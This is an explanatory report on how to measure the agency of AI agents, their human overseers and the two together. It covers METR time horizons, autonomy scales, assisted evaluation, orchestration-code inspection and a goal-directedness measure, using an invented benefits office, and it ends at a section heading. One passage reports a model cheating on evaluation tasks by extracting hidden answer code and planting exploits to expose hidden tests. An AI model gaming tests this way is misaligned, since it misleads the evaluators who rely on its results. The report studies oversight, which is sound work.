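# Measuring the Agency of AI Systems, of Human Overseers and of the Two Together

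## What does it mean to measure agency in an AI system, its overseer and the two together?

An AI agent is a software system, built around one or more AI models, that takes actions as well as producing text. It might search a database, run code, send a message or fill in a form. Organisations that use agents usually assign a person, the overseer, to monitor them and intervene when needed. An overseer whose job is to check one case at a time is called a reviewer. Measuring agency in the AI system, the overseer and the two together means measuring how much the system can and does decide, how much real judgement and influence the person keeps, and how well they decide together.

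A joint system consists of the AI, the human and the procedure that combines their judgements into one action. The procedure is included because it can change the result by itself. In a hypothetical benefits office, an AI recommends approving or refusing each claim, and a human reviewer confirms or overturns the recommendation. If a refusal takes effect unless the reviewer objects by the end of the day, the AI's recommended refusals become final whenever the reviewer is too busy to check them. If the reviewer must instead write down a reason before any refusal goes out, the same AI and reviewer may well decide the same claims differently.

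### Agency, autonomy, capability and latitude

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* defines an agent, in the broadest sense, as a being with the capacity to act. The standard conception is narrower and ties agency to intentional action, and intentional action to acting for a reason. It usually comes with a causal theory, in which an action is intentional when the agent's desires, beliefs and intentions cause it in the right way.

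That theory is hard to use for measuring agency in software, since nobody has settled whether an AI system has beliefs or desires. Some philosophers accept basic kinds of agency that need no mental representations. Daniel Dennett proposes ascribing agency wherever doing so successfully predicts behaviour, although most defenders of the standard theory reply that the right internal states must also be present. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, also don't require human-like mental states. Their example is a robot that crosses a room and completes complex tasks in it without having human-like beliefs about the room.

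For measurement, it is enough to define agency functionally, as the capacity to form an aim and act on it, without making any claim about consciousness. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines agency in nearly the same words and interprets "intention" loosely, as whatever prompts an action, so that one concept covers both people and machines.

Autonomy, as distinct from agency, is the extent to which an AI agent operates without its user's involvement. Feng et al. give two examples to show the difference. An agent that can only call a calculator, but runs continuously in the background and works through large volumes of sums unwatched, has low agency and high autonomy. Another agent has higher agency because it has many tools, but lower autonomy because it keeps asking its user for feedback before it continues. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026)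 adopts this distinction, treating agency and autonomy as independent design dimensions for regulated settings. It also states that the tools available to an agent shape its agency in practice.

Not everyone uses the words this way, and the differences can change how a system scores. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision. A developer can take a fixed model with fixed tools and choose how often it must consult its user. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define autonomy as the capacity to act without external direction or control. A very able system that has to ask permission at every step scores low on the first definition and possibly high on the second. Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013), in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, had already traced this confusion to two everyday senses of "autonomous". One is self-sufficiency, as when a person can live independently.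 The other is self-directedness, or freedom from outside control, as in an autonomous region.

Two further terms keep these senses apart. Capability is what a system can achieve when tested, whatever it does in use. Latitude is the freedom to decide and act that an agent has in use, whether people give it that freedom or the agent takes it. The definition includes freedom the agent takes because written permissions do not always hold in practice.

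The noun "agent" has no widely accepted definition either, as Lassiter and Bent (2026) found in *Defining AI Agents*. Even the leading AI companies stress different properties. OpenAI's definition emphasizes accomplishing tasks independently, while Anthropic's emphasizes a language model directing its own processes and use of tools. The label can apply to a program that calls one tool, a program that pursues an objective through many steps or a program that adapts over time, but each needs a different test. So saying that one system is "more agentic" than another is nearly useless without stating which property was measured.

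Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat efficacy, an agent's power to perceive and causally affect its environment, as separate from autonomy. An AI financial adviser that can only recommend trades differs greatly in efficacy from one that executes them. They call an environment "mediated" when the AI can affect the outside world only through human intermediaries. The AI in the benefits office works in a mediated environment because it moves no money and sends no letters. It can still have a large effect on claimants if people nearly always do what it recommends. On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's proposed scale, a system with intermediate impact through people gets the same grade as one with constrained impact that acts directly on the physical world.

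### Why one measurement cannot replace another

Capability tests dominate the evaluation of agents, but they are not enough to infer the agency of the overseer or of the two together, because a capable agent may work under tight restrictions. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, describe a framework from ExxonMobil that grades an agent once for what it is technically able to do and again for what the organisation authorises it to do. They compare this with employment, where someone may be able to do a task alone and still need approval first. Capability sets an upper bound on the authorised level but does not determine it. They apply the framework to a data engineering agent that the company had deployed, which they rated at a high capability level and deliberately held to a lower level of permitted autonomy. They also allow that a weaker system may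 receive more freedom than a stronger one, provided the weaker system's scope is narrow.

According to Bradshaw and colleagues, NASA's early Mars rovers had advanced capabilities for acting alone, but the consequences of failure were so serious that NASA had a sizeable team of engineers micromanage them. The researchers call this under-reliance, and they call the opposite error, giving a machine more freedom than its competence supports, over-trust. Detecting either error requires both a capability score and a record of the latitude the machine was given. Current software also seems to be under-relied on. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared usage data from the company's own products with outside capability tests and concluded that people give the company's models less latitude than the models can handle. Anthropic warns that the two kinds of figure are not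 directly comparable, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

An overseer's control has to be measured separately from the agent's autonomy, because an agent with little autonomy can still have an overseer with little control. An agent that stops for approval before every action has low autonomy by design, but its user may be clicking "approve" without reading. Feng and colleagues list this rubber-stamping among the open problems for agents whose users act mainly as approvers. The problem may also get worse with time. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that extended use of AI systems wears down the cognitive capacities that reliable oversight requires. Their position paper draws on work about automation and human-computer interaction, so it gives a reason to expect decline but doesn't measure how fast it happens. If they are right, a reviewer's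 good results in the first month are weak evidence about the third year, even if the reviewer's formal powers haven't changed.

We can infer even less about the person from a good joint result. If the benefits reviewer signs every recommendation without reading it, the office's decisions are exactly as good as the AI's alone. They may be very good, but none of the credit belongs to the reviewer. A diligent person can also make the decisions worse. Feng and colleagues point out that when the information is too complex for the user to understand, the user's involvement may introduce errors that the agent would have avoided. Evaluators therefore need to score the AI alone and the person alone, as well as the two together.

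Simply adding the two separate scores together does not work either. Bradshaw and colleagues argue that autonomy describes how the machine, the work and the situation interact, and they object to treating it as a component that engineers add to a system. They also argue that automating part of a job changes the work that remains for people. A reviewer who used to investigate claims and now checks recommendations has a different job, and skill at the old job may not carry over.

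Some researchers do fold the AI and its overseer into a single number. *Avatar Intelligence* (2026), a paper about persistent personal agents, proposes an Agentic Oversight Index (AOI) that starts from the net value an agent delivers and deducts a penalty for the burden it places on its user. The burden, P, covers such things as how often the user intervenes, how long supervision takes and how hard the decisions are. With delivered value held fixed, the index falls at a constant rate as the burden grows:

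∂AOI/∂P = −λ, where λ is greater than zero.

This is sensible to track for someone delegating errands, but it would mislead in the benefits office. Suppose two reviewers confirm the same recommendations, one after reading every file and the other after reading none. The outcomes are identical and the second reviewer did less work, so the index ranks the second arrangement higher. P records how much effort oversight took, but not whether that effort was any good. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) assesses both separately. It counts time and cognitive load, but also whether the overseer detects problems, how good the interventions are and how well the system recovers. It rejects the mere presence of an approval button as evidence of oversight.

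### Authority, ability and influence

Much of the confusion about the human overseer's agency comes from not distinguishing authority (what someone may do), ability (what they could do) and influence (what they in fact change). The benefits reviewer has authority if the office's rules allow them to overturn a recommendation. They have ability if they know benefits law, can open the claimant's file and have enough time per case to read it. They have influence to the extent that they change the outcomes of claims.

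*Meaningful human control* (2021) spells out ability in some detail. It includes the skill to perceive what is going on, to gather and analyse information, to decide and to carry the decision out, and it also includes resources such as tools and time. An automated car that alerts its driver at the very last second has reduced the driver's ability, whatever the driver's talent. Drawing on earlier work by Flemisch and colleagues, the paper puts the concepts in an order:

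responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability.

The principle is that people should answer only for what they have the authority to control, and should have authority only over what they can control. In the paper's example of a breach, a manager has the final say over hiring but little control over it, because they sign off an AI's recommendations without engaging in the assessment.

The inequality can fail at the other end. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) describes a double bind in which an organisation assigns someone a role but withholds the authority to control the processes that lead to the outcome. Timing can have much the same effect. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* observes that if an agent takes an irreversible step before it asks, the overseer has only been notified and has no control left.

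Influence needs the most careful interpretation of the three, because more of it is not always better. A reviewer who overturned recommendations by tossing a coin would change many outcomes, while one who changed nothing might have paid no attention or might have checked every file and found the AI right each time. A reviewer's influence also depends on the AI. In the *ResQu* model, when the human and the automation have similar preferences, the ratio between their capabilities is a main determinant of human responsibility. Upgrading the AI can therefore reduce a reviewer's influence even if their own skill and powers stay the same.

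Lawmakers have begun to put some of these distinctions into law. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission's *Article 14* lists forms of authority, such as the power to disregard, override or reverse a high-risk system's output, or to stop the system. The European Commission's *Article 26* makes ability a separate requirement. Organisations that deploy such systems must choose overseers with competence, training and authority, and must support them. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*, these duties start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk systems in the Act's Annex III.

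*Automated decision-making, including profiling*, from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, treats a decision as solely automated when no human is meaningfully involved in it. In the law firm Stevens & Bolton's summary of the standard, the person must have real authority, understand the basis for the output and be able to challenge or override it, and rubber-stamping is not enough.

Each of these properties requires different evidence. An inspector can determine authority from a rulebook or a list of software permissions, and can measure ability with a test, for instance on cases with known answers. To measure influence, the inspector needs a record of what the office decided and an estimate of the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened if one party had acted differently.

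### The benefits office in numbers

Suppose the invented office handles 1,000 claims. The AI recommends refusing 300 and approving 700. Someone later investigates every claim in full and establishes the ground truth, the correct answer in each case. The AI wrongly recommended refusing 60 claimants who were entitled to the money and approving 40 who were not. The reviewer, who has the authority to overturn any recommendation, overturns 50, some rightly and some wrongly.

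| AI recommendation | Claims | AI wrong | Reviewer overturns | Rightly | Wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 300 | 60 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Approve | 700 | 40 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 50 | 30 | 20 |

When reviewers decide claims of this kind without seeing the AI's recommendation, they are right in 85% of cases (this figure does not come from the table).

Measurement is easier in this example than in most real offices. Each claim has one recommendation and two possible outcomes, and somebody knows the right answer for every claim, whereas a real office seldom knows it for more than a sample. The AI also takes no steps of its own. An agent that wrote to employers, requested bank records and chose which claims to look at first would make many decisions per claim, and the reviewer might see only the last of them.

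The two rows are separate because a wrong refusal leaves someone without income they are entitled to, while a wrong approval costs public money. A single error count would hide that difference. The table also doesn't show how carefully the reviewer checked the 950 recommendations they left unchanged. The counts would be the same whether the reviewer studied every one of those files or opened none of them.

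## How much can an AI agent decide without human help?

Evaluators can assess how much an agent could decide alone before it is deployed. They can test how long a task it can complete, grade the role its design leaves to the user, measure how much help it needs to pass a test, or read its code. An agent can score high on one of these measures and low on another.

### Time horizons

The time horizon, the best-known capability measure for agents, expresses ability as a length of human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from the nonprofit research institute METR, defines the 50% time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that an AI model has a 50% chance of completing. A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours.

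METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the institute arrives at the number. It has over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, all of which a program can score. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do most of the tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. For the rest it relies on expert estimates or on times from its own quality checks. The agent then gets six attempts at each task. Finally METR fits a logistic curve, which, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, predicts the probability of success from the logarithm of the task's length. One way to write such a curve is:

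p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. Setting p to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, which is h / 4^(1/b).

The two horizons can be far apart. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, METR measured a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for that model and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. Those values imply a b of about 0.58, which gives a success rate of about 71% on one-hour tasks and 33% on sixteen-hour tasks. A hypothetical model with a steeper curve (b = 1.5) and the same 80% horizon would have a 50% horizon of only 68 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 looks more than four times as good on the 50% figure, but someone who needs an 80% success rate could trust both models with tasks of the same length.

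Even an 80% success rate is too low for much office work. In the invented benefits office, people who decide claims alone are right 85% of the time, so a manager there would want to know the horizon at 95% or 99%. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more tasks, and very short ones, and a few broken tasks would distort the result.

A horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, though it is also easily misread as the time an agent can run by itself. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. An agent also doesn't have a 50% chance of success on every task as long as its horizon. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes, the model always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An overseer can't learn from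 the horizon which group a task belongs to.

Long tasks matter for agency because their steps depend on one another. METR's example is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem and the agent has to work out what to try next. Separate short tasks don't count as one long task, so a thousand benefits claims that take a person twenty minutes each still count as twenty-minute tasks, even though they add up to 333 hours of work.

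### What the 2026 values can support

Horizons have grown quickly. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's estimates as 4 minutes for GPT-4 (released in March 2023), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use, with rougher data. It found similar exponential trends, but the horizons differed between areas, so a software horizon is little guide to how an agent would do at benefits claims.

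The recent values are also very uncertain. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) points out that the 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally. METR has few very long tasks, and the human times for those tasks are more often guesses. The evaluators also can't fix the top of the range without tasks that the model fails, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest they had.

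In May 2026 METR added Claude Mythos Preview. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* describes the model as reaching the upper edge of the range, at roughly 16 hours. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Revisions also change the estimates. When METR (2026) switched to a new set of tasks in January, it re-estimated 14 models. Most of the new values fell within the old confidence intervals, but METR had to correct a further statistical mistake in March.

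Cheating can change the result far more than any revision. METR (2026) began measuring OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same basic software set-up. METR considers a model to be cheating if it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies that the task forbids. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another it planted exploits in its intermediate submissions to expose the hidden tests. Depending on how evaluators score such runs, the model's horizon is 11.3 hours, 71 hours or over 270 hours.

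No scoring rule fully solves this problem. Counting a cheating run as a success credits the model with work it didn't do, while counting it as a failure assumes that the model couldn't have solved the task honestly. METR adds that the wording of the evaluation's prompts can affect how often a model cheats. Still, the cheating is evidence about latitude, because the model took a freedom that the task had denied it. An evaluator who reports only a corrected horizon omits this evidence.

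METR's more recent evaluations also draw on other evidence. In September 2026, METR (2026) spent ten business days testing Claude Opus 5.5 to judge whether it would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic. The five tasks included a contest to train a small language model quickly and a set of conceptual arguments. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that those capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

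The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes an alternative to pass-or-fail scoring. METR's "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which an agent and a human achieve the same improvement. METR estimated that people speeding up the training of a small language model spend about $2,500 for each 1% gained. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run on the same problem, and their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. The human figure is very uncertain, but the measure counts partial progress, which pass-or-fail scoring does not.

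### Do horizons carry over to real work?

Critics object most to the tasks. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, calls many of them extremely unrealistic, citing METR's own list of differences from real work: a program scores every task, no task involves other agents, resources are rarely scarce, and few mistakes have serious consequences. Witkin also objects that the people METR timed on the tasks are a small and biased sample. METR acknowledges that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, and reports that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole. It also says that someone who already knows the project would probably finish faster than the people it timed, so a 2-hour task is closer to what a new hire could do in two hours.

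OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents completed the company's own research tasks unaided. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that take a human two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that take four to eight. A model with a 12-hour horizon should pass more than half of the tasks in each group. The rate also depended on the kind of work, at 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

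Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes from such figures that METR's chart badly misleads people about what agents can do, and that the gap between forecasts and real work is widening. The first conclusion is persuasive if people expect an agent to match its horizon in their own workplace. But the two sets of figures are not directly comparable, because OpenAI estimated both the success rates and the human times for its own tasks. The OpenAI rates also at least doubled in seven months, so they do not suggest that progress has stalled. A horizon is most useful for comparing agents on the same tasks. An organisation that wants to know how well its own agent will do needs to test it on its own work.

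### Levels of autonomy

A horizon measures capability, while scales of autonomy grade how much say the user keeps. These scales derive from a ten-level one that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up in 1978 for remotely operated undersea machines. At the bottom the person does everything, and at the top the computer does the whole job and decides whether to inform the person at all. Two levels in the middle are easy to confuse. At one the computer acts if the person approves, and at the next it acts unless the person stops it in time.

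Feng and colleagues define five levels by the role left to the user. They illustrate all five with the same model, tools and request for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

| Level | User's role | Who plans the work | How the user exerts control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user | Directs everything; the agent acts only on request or after approval |
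| 2 | Collaborator | Both | Edits the plan and can take over the agent's work at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent, with the user's advice | Comments, asks for changes and can pause the agent |
| 4 | Approver | The agent | Resolves blockers and signs off consequential actions |
| 5 | Observer | The agent | Reads activity logs and can switch the agent off |

The biggest practical difference is between levels 3 and 4. A level 3 agent asks the user what the report should look like, whereas a level 4 agent chooses a casual, bullet-pointed format, asks the user to confirm it, and offers other formats if the user refuses. The user can still say no, but the agent now decides what the options are and when to ask. Feng and colleagues list as an open problem how an agent can reliably recognise which actions are consequential enough to need approval. If a level 4 agent fails to recognise such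 an action, it will go ahead without asking.

Scales that look alike can use the same word for different things. Lassiter and Bent compare several, including one by Morris and colleagues that grades the role of the AI. On that scale, "consultant" is a low level, at which the AI helps only when a person calls on it. On the scale by Feng and colleagues, the consultant is the user, and the agent does most of the work. An organisation that reports a "consultant-level" agent therefore needs to name the scale it used.

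Five roles also can't cover every procedure. When the benefits office's refusals take effect by default, the reviewer falls between approver and observer, because nothing waits for approval but the reviewer can do more than an observer, who could only shut the whole system down. The OECD's scale, which Lassiter and Bent also reproduce, fits this case better. It classes a system that proceeds only after approval as "low-action autonomy" and one that acts unless a person steps in as "medium-action autonomy".

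### Assisted evaluation

A developer can claim any level on such a scale, so Feng and colleagues propose a way to check, which they call an assisted evaluation. The agent works on test tasks with a standby user, either a person or another AI agent, who helps only as far as the current round allows. The procedure is a sketch, with three steps:

1. Run the agent with no help. If it reaches a chosen success threshold T on all the main tasks, it is a level 5 agent.
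2. If it falls short, raise the user's involvement one level at a time. The user first gives approvals and rejections, as at level 4, then advice, as at level 3, and so on until the agent reaches T. The user logs every intervention.
3. Assign the level that matches the logged involvement in the round where the agent passed.

Suppose the benefits office is considering a new agent that collects a claimant's records and decides the claim. The office tests it on 20 old claims with known answers and sets T at 18 correct. Working alone, the agent gets 12 right. It stalls on three claims because an employer's records system requires a staff sign-in, and gets five wrong because it misapplies the rule on part-time earnings. The office runs the test twice, once with an experienced caseworker as the helper and once with a trainee.

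| Round | Help allowed | Correct with the caseworker | Correct with the trainee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | Sign-ins and approvals | 15 | 15 |
| 3 | Advice | 19 | 17 |
| 4 | Shared work | Not needed | 18 |

The agent passes in round 3 with the caseworker, which gives it level 3, but only in round 4 with the trainee, which gives it level 2. The agent is the same in both cases, so the test partly measured the helper. An evaluator can limit this problem by using the same helper for every agent and reporting how well that helper does alone. The level also depends on the threshold. If the office had accepted 15 correct answers, the agent would have reached level 4 with either helper.

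A deeper problem is that the test finds the least help an agent needs to succeed, which depends heavily on capability, and Feng and colleagues separate capability from autonomy. If the developer fixed the agent's mistake about part-time earnings, the agent would need less help and move up a level, even if its permissions and its habits of asking stayed the same. The result is best read as the most autonomy the agent can have and still perform acceptably.

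A lower level doesn't guarantee lower risk either. In the example, three of the claims needed only a sign-in. Feng and colleagues argue that an agent that can earn revenue alone is about as risky as one that needs only a simple approval from its user, though a safety framework may rate the first as more dangerous. This matters because, as they note, companies including Anthropic and Google DeepMind have used the ability to complete certain tasks autonomously as a threshold for extra safeguards. An evaluator should record what kind of help the agent needed to succeed, because a need for expert help may be a real barrier, while a need for a routine click probably isn't.

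Feng and colleagues propose using these evaluations to support autonomy certificates. A certificate would state the maximum level at which an agent can operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. The developer would submit the agent with an "autonomy case", an evidence-based argument that the agent behaves at the claimed level and no higher. An outside body would then run private tests before issuing the certificate. A new tool or environment could invalidate the certificate, and the developer would have to renew it.

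Certificates could also help people who combine several agents. A group of only level 1 agents would wait for instructions, while a group of level 5 agents might communicate so little that people would struggle to steer or audit it. But a certificate would have the same weaknesses as the tests behind it. It would limit how far the agent may act without its user, but it would not show that the user is paying attention.

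### Code inspection

Running an agent to test its autonomy costs money, and the agent may do something harmful during the test. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) instead read the agent's orchestration code, which connects a language model to its tools, to other agents and to the user. They worked with AutoGen, a popular open-source framework for building agents, and scored five attributes as lower, middle or higher autonomy.

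| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Higher autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Can run any code |
| Environment | Limits on internet access, memory and computing power | Access to the internet and the host machine |
| Orchestration | Fixed sequence of interactions | No limit on interactions |
| Human in the loop | Always consults the user | Never consults the user |
| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | No logs |

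Actions and environment determine the agent's possible impact, and the other three attributes describe oversight. Many of the scores depend on a setting in the code. For example, AutoGen has a parameter for human input that a developer sets to "always", "terminate" or "never".

Three researchers scored ten AutoGen applications and then agreed on final scores. Eight scored high on actions, and seven scored high on the human-in-the-loop attribute, which means their agents ran without consulting the user. All ten had logs. Most developers had kept the framework's default settings, so Cihon and colleagues suggest that better defaults could be an easy way to influence how much oversight agents get. One application, Composio, consistently overrode a default that confines code to a protected container.

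The researchers also measured how far the scorers agreed before reaching their consensus, using Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It was 0.64 overall, which they call substantial, but only 0.30 for actions. Developers can add their own tools or use other frameworks, so the AutoGen settings don't show everything an agent can do. This is a serious weakness, because an inspector would want a list of possible actions more than anything else from the code.

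It is also hard to tell from code how an agent and its user interact. An AutoGen agent set to "always" ask for human input may still carry on after a delay if its developer has configured an automatic reply. Two of the applications, Dream Team and GraphRAG, each had one sub-agent that involved a person, while the sub-agents doing the work ran without one. Yet the consensus rating on the human-in-the-loop attribute was high autonomy for Dream Team and low autonomy for GraphRAG. Cihon and colleagues ask whether an agent that seeks approval after trying several search tools is more autonomous than one that seeks approval after each mouse click, and they think the answer may depend on which actions need approval.

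Code inspection also cannot assess whether the user is competent to respond, or detect behaviour that emerges only when the agent runs. It is therefore most useful as an early screen. Before an organisation switches an agent on, inspection can show that the agent has no technical barrier to running arbitrary code. To learn whether people check the agent's work, the organisation needs records of the agent's use.

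### Agentic profiles

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give each system an "agentic profile" with separate grades for autonomy (A.0 to A.5), efficacy (E.0 to E.5), goal complexity (GC.0 to GC.5) and generality (G.0 to G.5). The autonomy scale is adapted from the one for self-driving cars. Goal complexity rises as an agent can break a goal into subgoals and balance them, but separate tests are needed to tell whether an agent is really pursuing a goal. Generality is the range of tasks an agent can do. They profile four systems, most of them now old: a program that plays the board game Go, a chatbot, a language model with tools and a driverless car.

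| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

A scale of autonomy alone would not distinguish AlphaGo from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which has the same autonomy grade, even though AlphaGo can affect nothing beyond a game of Go and Claude can operate a computer. Adding up the grades doesn't help much either. Claude totals 13 and the Waymo car 14, but their risks are different. The car can injure people but does only one kind of job, while Claude has less direct physical effect but can go wrong in many more kinds of work. A regulator would want crash data and remote monitoring for the car, and a much wider range of tests for Claude.

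A profile also shows what changed when an organisation modifies a system. If the benefits office removed its reviewer, the AI's autonomy would rise. If the office kept the reviewer but let the AI write to employers directly, the AI's efficacy would rise. A single total could rise by the same amount in both cases, so managers could not tell from it whether to bring back the review or withdraw the access. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel stress that profiles are dynamic, since the same underlying model can have a very different profile once developers give it new tools.

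The other measures can supply some of the grades. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest approximating goal complexity by the length of the tasks an agent can complete, compared with the human effort involved. This is close to what a time horizon measures. Code inspection could help grade autonomy and efficacy.

The efficacy scale fits current software agents less well. It distinguishes simulated, mediated and physical environments, and an agent that transfers money online without a human intermediary doesn't clearly belong in any of them. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a grade of E.3 because it works mainly through people but can also act more directly through other software. They describe their efficacy grades as heuristics that need refinement.

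The grades are also ordinal, so the step from A.1 to A.2 may not be as large as the step from A.4 to A.5, and averages of the grades have no clear meaning. The grades depend on the assessor's judgement too. Raters in the AutoGen study disagreed about what the agents could do, even though they had specific settings to look for. Assessors working from a profile's looser descriptions would probably disagree at least as much, so several people should grade each system independently and publish how far they agreed.

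## Can an agent's pursuit of goals be measured?

An agent pursues a goal if it picks actions because of what they lead to, and would pick different ones if they led to something else. Time horizons and autonomy levels measure what an agent achieves and how much help it needs, not whether it pursues a goal. An agent can do well without pursuing one. For example, 720 of the 1,000 claimants in the invented benefits office are entitled to the money, so a program that approved every claim without opening a file would be right 72% of the time.

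Failure is just as hard to interpret, because an agent may miss a goal through lack of effort or ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, argue that task performance is a better measure of capability than of goal-directedness. Researchers have tried to isolate goal-directedness by testing how well a goal predicts an agent's behaviour, comparing an agent's results with what its abilities allow, and looking for goals inside the model.

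### Goals as predictions

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) starts from Dennett's view that we are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. Its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better an observer can predict an agent's behaviour by assuming that it pursues a particular goal than by assuming that it chooses at random.

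Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a small grid, with cheese on the left or the right. The mouse sees the cheese and moves towards it or away from it. The candidate goal is a utility function, U, which gives +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.

The observer needs to predict what a cheese-seeking mouse would do. A perfect optimiser is a poor model because it never errs, so one wrong turn by the real mouse would refute it. MacDermott and colleagues use a family of imperfect optimisers instead. For each level of average utility that the mouse could reach, they take the most random behaviour that reaches it, which avoids assuming anything else about the mouse. For a single decision, this gives a "soft" optimiser that chooses option d in situation s with probability:

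π_β(d | s) = exp(β · E[U | d, s]) / Σ exp(β · E[U | d′, s])

Here E[U | d, s] is the expected utility of option d, and the sum runs over all the options d′. The parameter β sets how reliably the soft optimiser picks the best option. When β is zero, the optimiser chooses at random, and as β grows, it gets closer to always choosing the best option.

MEG is the average log-probability that the best-fitting soft optimiser assigns to the agent's real choices, minus the log-probability that random guessing assigns to them. With n options:

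MEG = max over β of E[log π_β(d | s) − log(1/n)]

For an agent that makes several decisions, the formula sums the bracket over all of them.

Suppose the mouse moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. If a soft optimiser does so with probability q, the average log-probability of the mouse's choices is 0.8 ln q + 0.2 ln(1 − q). This is highest when q is also 0.8, where it equals −0.50. Random guessing gives ln 0.5, or −0.69. So:

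MEG = −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19 nats

A nat is the unit of information used with natural logarithms, and 0.69 nats equal one bit. If the mouse always moves towards the cheese, the best prediction is q = 1. Since ln 1 is zero, the score is 0.69 nats, the maximum for a choice between two options.

| How often the agent picks the better option | MEG in nats |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.69 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 72% | 0.10 |
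| 80% | 0.19 |
| 90% | 0.37 |
| 100% | 0.69 |

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese is as predictable as one that always runs towards it, which explains the top row. MacDermott and colleagues note that an evaluator who dislikes this result can give worse-than-random behaviour a negative sign.

The benefits AI is right on 90% of claims, so it scores 0.37 nats per claim towards the goal of deciding correctly (assuming each file contains enough to settle the claim). But the program that approves everything scores 0.10, although it doesn't distinguish between claims. Its score would drop to zero if only half the claimants were entitled. MEG depends on the mix of cases, so an evaluator should choose a mix in which giving the same answer every time doesn't score well.

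MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG on a simulated agent crossing a windy grid beside a cliff. The score fell towards zero as they made the agent's moves more random. It also fell when they enlarged the goal from one square to four, even though the agent still behaved optimally. Many behaviours reach an easy goal, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it. The score stayed high when an algorithm could search for the goal that best fitted the agent's behaviour, because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares, and "reach those squares" described this better than the goal the researchers had set.

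The search for a goal needs limits, because any fixed behaviour looks perfectly goal-directed if the goal can be "do exactly that". For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues warn that scoring a language model against the text it produces would not reveal much. Conversely, an agent's MEG will be misleadingly low if it pursues something the evaluator didn't think to measure.

MEG also requires the evaluator to know what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently. Suppose the office suspects that its AI is aiming for recommendations that the reviewer will leave unchanged. The reviewer leaves 95% of them unchanged. If the reviewer has a firm view on every claim and would have overturned the opposite recommendation in those cases, the AI scores 0.49 towards this goal, more than it scores towards being correct. If the reviewer would have left any recommendation unchanged, the AI scores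 zero, because its choice doesn't affect whether the recommendation stands. The two cases look the same in the office's records, so the office would have to show the reviewer some reversed recommendations to tell them apart.

### Adjusting for capability

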